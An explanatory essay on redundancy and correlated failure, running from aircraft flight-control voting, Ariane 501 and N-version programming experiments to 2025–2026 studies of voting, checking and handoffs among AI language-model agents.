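Each flight computer contains three computing "lanes", for nine in all. Bartley calls the lanes identical, but a later patent application, Yeh's *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (2005), states that the three lanes in each computer use dissimilar processors and compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). FlightGlobal also reports that the lanes have different microprocessors and separate power supplies, but that they all perform identical calculations. Bartley probably meant that the lanes do the same job.

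The differences protect the aircraft against a design flaw in one type of processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in any source code the lanes shared. Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled in a newsgroup post that the lanes did share source code, compiled with three compilers, though he was unsure of his memory.

The system compares results at several levels:

- **Sensors:** For a critical measurement such as height above the ground, the computers take the middle of three readings. If one altimeter fails and the other two later disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both.
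- **Lanes:** One lane in each computer acts as master and transmits the results, while the other two make the same calculations. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two shut it out. The computer can run normally on two lanes, but it shuts down if another fails.
- **Computers:** Each computer compares its command for every actuator with those of the other two and sends out the middle value. Every actuator unit should therefore receive the same command from all three.

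In Boeing's patent for the system, *Multiaxis redundant fly-by-wire primary flight control system*, each actuator unit normally follows the flight computer in its own channel, but it also tests the commands before acting on them and switches to another computer if they fail. The patent describes three actuator units, one fewer than the aircraft has, so the details may have changed before the 777 flew.

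The control surfaces also have redundant actuators, with two on each elevator and three on the rudder. If one elevator actuator fails, its control unit stops it from responding to commands but lets it move at a limited rate, so that the other actuator can still move the surface. Even working actuators push against each other, because no two are exactly alike and each pushes the surface toward a slightly different position. The computers measure the pressure in each actuator and adjust the commands until the opposing forces are gone.

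Airlines can use some of this redundancy to postpone repairs until an aircraft reaches a suitable base. FlightGlobal reports that a 777 can fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes out of action. According to Bartley, it can carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes, if they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer out. Until the repair, the aircraft takes off with fewer working spares than its design provides, so a reliability figure for a fully working 777 does not apply to those flights.

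The formulas can give failure rates that are too low to believe. Suppose that a lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, that a computer needs two of its three lanes, and that the aircraft needs one of its three computers. With perfect coverage, a computer fails on about 3 flights in a million, and all three fail on the same flight about 2.7 times in 10¹⁷. A fleet that made a million flights a year would lose all three computers on a flight about once every 37 billion years. An error common to all nine lanes is bound to be more likely than that.

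Boeing planned for the loss of all three computers anyway. In that case, the actuator units ignore the data buses and use signals straight from the sensors on the pilot's controls. The pilot can also select this mode with a switch. The aircraft loses protections such as the extra resistance in the wheel when a pilot banks too steeply, but it remains flyable. The pilot also has some mechanical controls, including a cable from the wheel that moves two of the spoiler panels on the wings and a backup control for the horizontal stabiliser.

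## Why do redundant components fail together?

The formulas for spares and voters assume that components fail independently, but redundant components often fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure when a single cause is responsible. The cause may lie in the components' surroundings or in a design they share.

The British Airways 747 that flew into volcanic ash in June 1982 lost all four engines within minutes, as ESA's *Ash plume shuts down BA jet engines* (2010) recounts. At the shutdown rate quoted earlier for one type of 747 engine, independent failures would stop all four on about three in every 10¹⁷ ten-hour flights. But all four were taking in the same ash-filled air. They also recovered together. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-236B G-BDXH, Thursday 24 June 1982*, the aircraft had been cruising at 37,000 feet, and the crew restarted one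 engine at about 13,000 feet and then the others in succession.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because the two systems that measured its attitude and movements in space shared a design. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), which presented the findings of an independent inquiry board, reports that these inertial reference systems failed simultaneously. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

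Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other a hot spare. The software came from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold large values, and the conversion was unprotected because the number had stayed small on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large to convert. The spare failed first, and the active unit hit the same error a fraction of a second later. The designers had assumed that such an error would come from a random hardware fault, which is best handled by shutting down the faulty unit and switching to the other. Both units shut down as designed, which left no working unit to switch to.

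The Ariane software and the 747's engines in ash both failed outside the operating envelope, in conditions their designers had not planned for. A long record of independent failures inside the envelope is poor evidence about what happens outside it, because there every copy meets the same new condition at the same time.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers devised a simple way to include shared causes in the arithmetic. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that also defeat its partners. If each component fails with probability q and either one is enough, a pair fails with probability

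βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 0.001 and β is 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million missions, compared with once if the failures were independent.

A third component lowers the figure only from 51 to 50 in a million, because adding components does not change the shared term. Adding spares can never reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/β compared with a single component, which here is 20. Reducing β to 1% helps far more. The pair then fails about 11 times in a million, the same as a pair with independent failures and 99% coverage. In both cases, the spare cannot compensate for one failure in a hundred, however reliable it is.

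Designers can reduce β, the fraction of a component's failures that have a cause shared with its redundant counterparts, by giving redundant components separate power supplies, compartments or manufacturers. Estimating β is harder because engineers rely on records of similar equipment, and a new design has no such records. A single value also averages over very different causes of failure. β may be close to zero for worn bearings, but it is 1 for a software fault in identical copies that receive the same inputs.

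### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

One remedy for shared software faults is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Its reliability calculations assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

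Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The decision depended on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Each program had a different set of tests so that testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

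Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Twenty-three programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times.

Given their individual failure rates, two or more of the programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The total of 1,255 is 100.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

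Every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so a common education at one of them does not explain the result. The mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

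Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. A later paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reports apparently different errors that caused failures on the same inputs. Some special cases were difficult at several points in the solution, so programmers made different mistakes on them.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, objected that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process", not the method as his group at UCLA practised it. He and his former students also criticised the small scale of the task and the amount of testing. In a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

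Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. A voter compares outputs, so the test is whether programs fail on the same inputs, and the UCLA team had published no analysis of that. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their programs failed on average only 0.07% of the time, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The long, detailed UCLA specification had also dictated many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

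The most useful response was another experiment, led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, in which John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how 60 programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, this team also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, although its development method closely resembled UCLA's.

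Some evidence supports the critics. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that another analysis of 20 programs found 61 distinct faults, only seven of which were common to several programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

Better testing therefore seems likely to reduce the number of shared failures, but it may not reduce their proportion. Tests after acceptance in the UCLA experiment found five more faults, two of them identical. This sample is tiny, but Knight and Leveson had suggested a reason to expect such a pattern. A programmer's personal slips may be easier to catch than a misunderstanding that many people share, including the people who write the tests. If so, testing would lower q in the earlier formula while raising β.

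Many later summaries overstate Knight and Leveson's conclusion. They rejected the assumption that different versions fail independently, but only for one small program, with versions written mostly by students with little professional experience. They did not claim that N-version programming fails to improve reliability.

### Why independent programmers fail alike

The theory of these shared failures came before the main results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered all the programmers who might write a given program. They defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is.

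Now choose two programmers at random and keep them apart. On any particular input, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance, that is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

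Suppose programs never fail on 90% of inputs and each have a 1% chance of failing on the other 10%. The average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.01², or ten in a million. One of those ten comes from the square of the mean failure probability, and the other nine come from the variance in that probability across inputs.

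Throughout the table, the average program has 1,000 failures in a million, while the difficulty becomes concentrated in fewer and fewer inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard input | Both of two programs fail, per million | Majority of three fails, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 280 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
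| 0.125% | 80% | 800 | 1,120 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Voting among programs stops helping once half of all programmers get the hard inputs wrong. Beyond that point it usually does harm, because the wrong programs outvote the right ones. Hardware voting has the same threshold, but here it applies to each input separately, so a program that is right 99.9% of the time overall can still be part of a wrong majority on the hard inputs.

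Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much a designer could overestimate reliability by assuming that programs fail independently. In their hypothetical distribution, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five such programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but would reduce them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. They also showed that in some cases adding programs helps at first and then makes the system less reliable.

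All these distributions were hypothetical. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that nobody can measure θ for a new product, since that would require many independent programs for the same job. The model describes averages over all the programs that people might write, so a particular pair may do much better or worse than the average. It gives a reason not to assume that failures are independent, but it cannot replace measuring the system itself.

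### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every programmer comes from the same population. A manager could instead make the teams work differently, for example with different programming languages and testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the chance that one program of each type fails on the same input is

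(mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for programs from one method tend to be easy for programs from the other, the pair is more reliable than independence predicts. Suppose a program from either method fails 1% of the time on a tenth of all inputs and never on the rest. If the hard inputs are the same for both programs, they fail together ten times in a million. If only a tenth of the hard inputs overlap, they fail together once in a million, as independence predicts, and if none overlap, they never fail together.

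There is little sign that designers can deliberately make failures negatively correlated, so that components fail together less often than they would by chance. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the correlation was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in a rather contrived dataset from an exercise in which researchers planted errors. They believe that two development methods will always differ somewhat, so forcing teams to use different ones should help on average if the methods are equally good. But a method chosen for being different may produce worse programs, which can cancel the benefit. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for voting among three programs.

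Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers to keep the versions independent, and it regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. A mistake in the requirements would affect every version, even if the code was different.

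### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Cost was always a strong argument against N-version programming, since a company had to pay for each version. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a description, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems running 23 models from several companies, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

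The agents reproduced the human result. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, but 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the other 21 failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these pairs, the two programs came from different agents or were written in different languages.

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a circle with the longest side as its diameter is smaller and still contains all three. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this error looks like a mistake in geometry. It resembles the errors people made in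 1986, and a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

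One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Without it, the single programs would average about 173 failures, so much of the improvement to 131 came from outvoting that one program. More thorough acceptance testing might have removed it with less effort.

Almost all the failures that remain after voting are shared. The worst group failed 419 times, and the groups that failed at all averaged about 416, so a group either avoided the common fault or failed on nearly all the inputs that trigger it. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts a similar number of failures to that observed. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If they all failed on roughly the same 419 inputs, the difficulty of those inputs is 18/48, or 0.375, and a majority of three would be wrong on about 32% of them. That is about 133 failures, compared with the 131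 observed. On the same assumption, a vote of five would still fail about 115 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reports a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks and compared votes among the rest with the average program. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and votes among five achieved 44%. Average reliability, measured as the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five.

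The choice of model mattered most. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, three versions achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain and five achieved 0.24. The best pairing of models achieved 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt style hardly helped.

Programs that fail on different inputs can have the same fault. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, but most came from the same error in reasoning. A designer who chooses versions because their test results differ might therefore get less diversity than expected.

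No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when paired with its strongest partner. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, and it excluded problems that most programs solved, so its exact figures may not apply to current models or easier work. A developer should still compare a vote with the best available program rather than the average one, which is much easier to beat.

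### Why voting still helps

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed about 700 times in a million on average, and Knight and Leveson later reported about 40 failures in a million for majority votes of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the figure would have been about one. Voting therefore achieved about 94% of the possible reduction in failures, yet the voted systems still failed about 40 times as often as independence predicts. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, voting achieved about 66% of the possible reduction.

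Voting helps even when programs do not fail independently, as long as most of them are right on the inputs where some are wrong. The vote then removes every failure confined to a minority. The same condition applies when several language models vote on an answer while a task is running. Independence matters when a designer multiplies failure rates to claim that three ordinary programs make an extraordinarily reliable system. Designers are strongly tempted to do this because regulators usually expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, a rate too low to confirm by testing.

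Averages also hide much variation. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-program voting systems from the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so no vote could have improved on them. Voting is most valuable as protection for a buyer who cannot tell which program is unreliable.

### When redundancy itself causes trouble

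In the examples so far, redundancy has at worst wasted money or outvoted a correct program. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that safety devices and backups make a system more complex, and that complexity creates interactions that nobody foresees. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

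The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to the people around the system, drawing on the handling of nuclear weapons and the guarding of nuclear sites. People may take less care when they believe someone else will catch their mistakes. Organisations may also take greater risks because of the extra safety, so the system ends up no safer than before.

The first Space Shuttle launch supports the argument about complexity. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main computers. NASA engineers found that each start-up of the main computers had about a 1 in 67 chance of setting their timing slightly wrong relative to the backup's, and that this had happened that day. They restarted the computers, and the Shuttle flew on 12 April.

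This fault arose from the need to keep separate computers synchronized, so a Shuttle with one computer could not have had it. The backup stopped the launch even though the other four computers agreed. The delay was only two days because the fault appeared on the ground, where stopping was safe. Crews never had to hand control to the backup in 135 missions, so the record does not show how much risk it removed.

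The early case for N-version programming provides some evidence for Sagan's point about care. Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis as suggesting that developers could reduce costs and increase reliability by combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and testing. They also mention a proposal to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. Airlines also openly use some of their redundancy for convenience, as with the three-engine flight towards London and the 777's postponed repairs, but rules limit how much they may use.

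The beta-factor formula can be used to estimate roughly how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of redundancy. If a single component has a failure probability of 0.001 and β is 5%, a redundant pair is more likely to fail than that single component only if carelessness raises the failure probability of each component in the pair above about 0.0156, nearly 16 times the original figure. This assumes that β stays the same, which it might not if the same careless people maintain both components.

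Much less added complexity can cancel the benefit of a spare when the original component is already very reliable. Littlewood and colleagues likewise expect software diversity to improve even highly reliable systems only if the added complexity does not offset the gain. Adding a spare to the component that fails 1,000 times in a million missions removes about 949 of those failures, so the system is still far more reliable even if the switches and synchronisation cause a few. If the component already fails only once in a million missions, a spare makes the system less reliable when the equipment that manages it causes more than about one failure in a million.

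## Do several AI models make a more reliable agent than one?

The easiest way to add redundancy to an AI agent is to run it again and compare the answers. An operator can also ask a different model, or have one model check another's work. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In one experiment, a small model used repeated votes to complete more than a million steps without a mistake. In another, a second copy of a model failed on nearly every task the first had failed.

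### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew. A model that gets 99% of moves right will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

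*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle perfectly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. MAKER called the model separately for each move. Each call received a strategy, the previous move and the current disk positions, and returned the next move and the new positions. These went into the next call, so no call had to read the whole history.

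For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded any answer that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens (word fragments). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers suspected that a long or misformatted answer meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so they drew a new sample instead of repairing the answer.

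The chance that this vote picks the right move has a simple formula. Suppose each sample is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If every vote in it is swapped, the result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, and one of the two answers must eventually win, so the right answer wins with probability

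1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an accuracy of p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes about a third more calls. At this accuracy, each extra vote of lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A simple majority of three samples would get about 300 of the moves wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for a lead of three to give a better than 95% chance of success.

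### What the vote depends on

Voting requires small steps with answers that a program can compare exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, only about one sample in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the system would almost never see two matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The right answer also has to be more likely than any wrong one on every step, because a single wrong step makes the whole run fail. Suppose that on one move the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three votes then picks the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers that to 16%.

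Finally, errors on repeated samples of a step have to be nearly independent. In two test runs over the same 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers accepted overlong answers and repaired misformatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspect answers improved average accuracy slightly, but the larger benefit was that it removed much of this overlap.

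The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model could follow instructions for a very long time. A short program can also solve the puzzle. The researchers describe only preliminary work on having models divide up a task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. MAKER is strong evidence that voting can remove random slips, but most work isn't a list of identical steps with a known method.

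### When copies fail together

All of MAKER's voters were copies of one model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often copies fail together on more everyday tasks, using 18,000 retail and finance "missions" in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions included applying refund policies, checking transaction limits and screening names against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results, so no model's judgement could bias them.

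The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. In a third of the missions the second agent ran the same model, in another third it ran a smaller model from the same company, and in the rest it ran a model from Google.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Missions in 6,000 where only the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (a copy) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 189 |
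| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 66 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 289 |

When at least one of the two copies failed, both failed 90% of the time. The handoff could explain some of this, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried two arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's work, and those agents still failed together far more often than chance predicts.

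The researchers compared the pairs using the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for two copies of the same model, 131 for the two Mistral models and 107 for the pair from different companies. Using a different model therefore reduced the dependence considerably, but the further drop from also changing the company could have been due to chance. The researchers disclosed that they chose this measure after seeing the data. They did so because their planned measure also changes when one model fails more often than the other.

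The last column of the table is more useful for choosing a backup agent, because it counts the missions on which the second agent succeeded after the first had failed. A copy of the first agent did this 189 times. The smaller Mistral model did it only 66 times because it failed so often, although its failures were less closely tied to the first agent's. Even Gemma, the best of the three, would have rescued fewer than 5% of missions, and only if something had been able to tell which agent was right.

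This experiment tested one alternative model from each company, so it is weak evidence that the company never matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a broader comparison, reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If overlap continues to increase with accuracy, changing models will provide less diversity as models improve.

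MAKER and the missions both used little deliberate randomness, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. If a model only occasionally gets the next move wrong, another try will usually produce the right one. But if it misreads a refund policy, a copy is likely to misread it too. In earlier experiments with independently written programs, voting also failed to remove errors caused by misunderstandings that the programmers shared.

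### A lower bound that does not assume independence

Shared failures make a pair of agents less reliable when a job needs only one of them to succeed, but more reliable when it needs both, because the failures are concentrated in fewer missions. If the two copies had failed independently, both would have succeeded on 38% of missions, but both succeeded on 60%.

An engineer who assumes nothing about how failures overlap can often guarantee very little. Suppose a mission succeeds only if all four of its agents succeed, and each agent succeeds 75% of the time. Each agent could fail on a different quarter of the missions, and then every mission would fail, so the guaranteed success rate is zero.

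Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often pairs and groups of three agents succeed on the same missions. These measurements rule out many possible patterns of failure. Their method allows for sampling error and finds the remaining pattern in which all the agents succeed together least often. The search is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly, though the number of patterns doubles with each extra agent.

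One test of this method used four copies of Mistral Small over 717 missions. Using only the results for individual agents and pairs, the method guaranteed that all four would succeed on at least 25% of missions. Adding the results for groups of three raised this bound to 41%. The observed rate was 53%. A team that has run the complete system can calculate a tighter bound directly from its observed success rate, so the method is most useful when a team has tested the agents only in smaller groups. Either bound applies only to the same mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents.

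An engineer might instead fit a standard statistical model of how failures overlap. In one simulation, such a statistical model matched every individual and pair result but was still wrong. Its lower bound should have been correct in 95% of trials, but it was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

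### Does a vote beat the best model?

As with programs, the useful comparison is between the models' combined vote and the best single model. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, using a program that reads official web pages about chemicals and extracts their hazard codes. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the codes on the European Chemicals Agency's page.

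Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 times, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a company can run on its own computers, failed 30 times. The system kept only the hazard codes that at least two models reported. This vote failed once in 90 attempts, and it prevented the other 36 of the 37 individual failures from affecting the result. It therefore protected against the weakest model but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

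The one failure came from the voting rule. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and the rule then required the two remaining models to agree. Qwen left out a code that GPT-5-mini had reported, so the system left it out too.

Tunctürk and colleagues also combined the models' separate records and estimated that the vote would fail 3.6–6.2% of the time, compared with 8.2–12.6% for Gemini, the middle model, and 0.05–3.6% for GPT-5-mini. To test the design, they then assumed that the voting program itself failed 5% of the time, a rate they had not measured. This raised the vote's range to 8.3–10.8% and erased most of its advantage over Gemini.

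Nine substances are too few to rank these systems with confidence. All of Gemini's failures involved one substance, so ten runs on each page gave much less information than ten separate pages would have. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped. The models may also have memorized some of the codes during training.

Larger panels show the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

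n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge won by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

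Kohli identified the best judge from the same questions used for the comparison, which makes that judge look slightly better than it is. Many of the questions were also ambiguous enough for people to disagree about, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Law exam questions are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

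### When a checking model helps

A checker doesn't have to produce the answer, only to notice when it is wrong. But if it shares the first model's misunderstanding, it will approve the mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5%, both models would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 2.5% of the time if the correlation were 0.3.

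The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Even after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity for signs that a claim was true. With one type of classifier, choosing the two models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than one picked only because it comes from a different family.

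A program can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can prompt both models with the question of whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If a model answers yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. This test misses cases where a model confidently gets the whole comparison backwards, which Gorbett and colleagues found was a common way for models to fail together.

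*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate what a checker adds. A checker that would normally catch a fraction q of an agent's errors catches only q(1 − ρ) if a fraction ρ of those errors have a cause that also affects the checker. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and tries once more whenever the checker rejects its answer. A checker that catches 80% of errors reduces the failure rate to 2.8%, but only to 6.4% if half of the errors have a cause that also affects the checker. The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer. Real checkers sometimes do, and the second attempt may then replace a right answer with a wrong one.

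A checker that doesn't see the first agent's notes and reasoning might share fewer of its mistakes. Anchan and Sen consider this plausible but have not tested it. Changing the type of checker may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements. Both kinds made errors on the same cases, so passing uncertain cases from one to the other gained little.

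Ordinary software avoids many of these shared errors because it does not depend on a model's reading of the task. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops a theory of agent teams whose work passes through proof checkers and test programs. The theory assumes that a check may time out or give no result but never approves anything false. A missing result is visible, so another agent or check can supply it. If a check on four steps of a proof passes, all four are right. If it fails, at least one is wrong, and more checks are needed to find which.

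Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that code that passes its tests is correct. That assumption suits a formal proof checker better than a set of software tests. A deterministic check can miss errors if it doesn't cover everything the user needs. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, 21 of the 48 programs that passed all 200 acceptance tests later failed on other inputs.

### What it costs to pass work between agents

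Dividing a job among agents gives each one less to read, but information may be lost at each handoff. Anchan and Sen measured both effects on a bookkeeping task in which an agent had to keep a running balance through up to 100 transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

When a single agent handled every transaction, its error rate per transaction rose from about 2% early on to 68% once its history passed 36,000 tokens. These figures exclude percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. In the divided version, a new agent took over after every five transactions, starting from a short note that gave the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions.

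| Transactions | One agent: final balance correct | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

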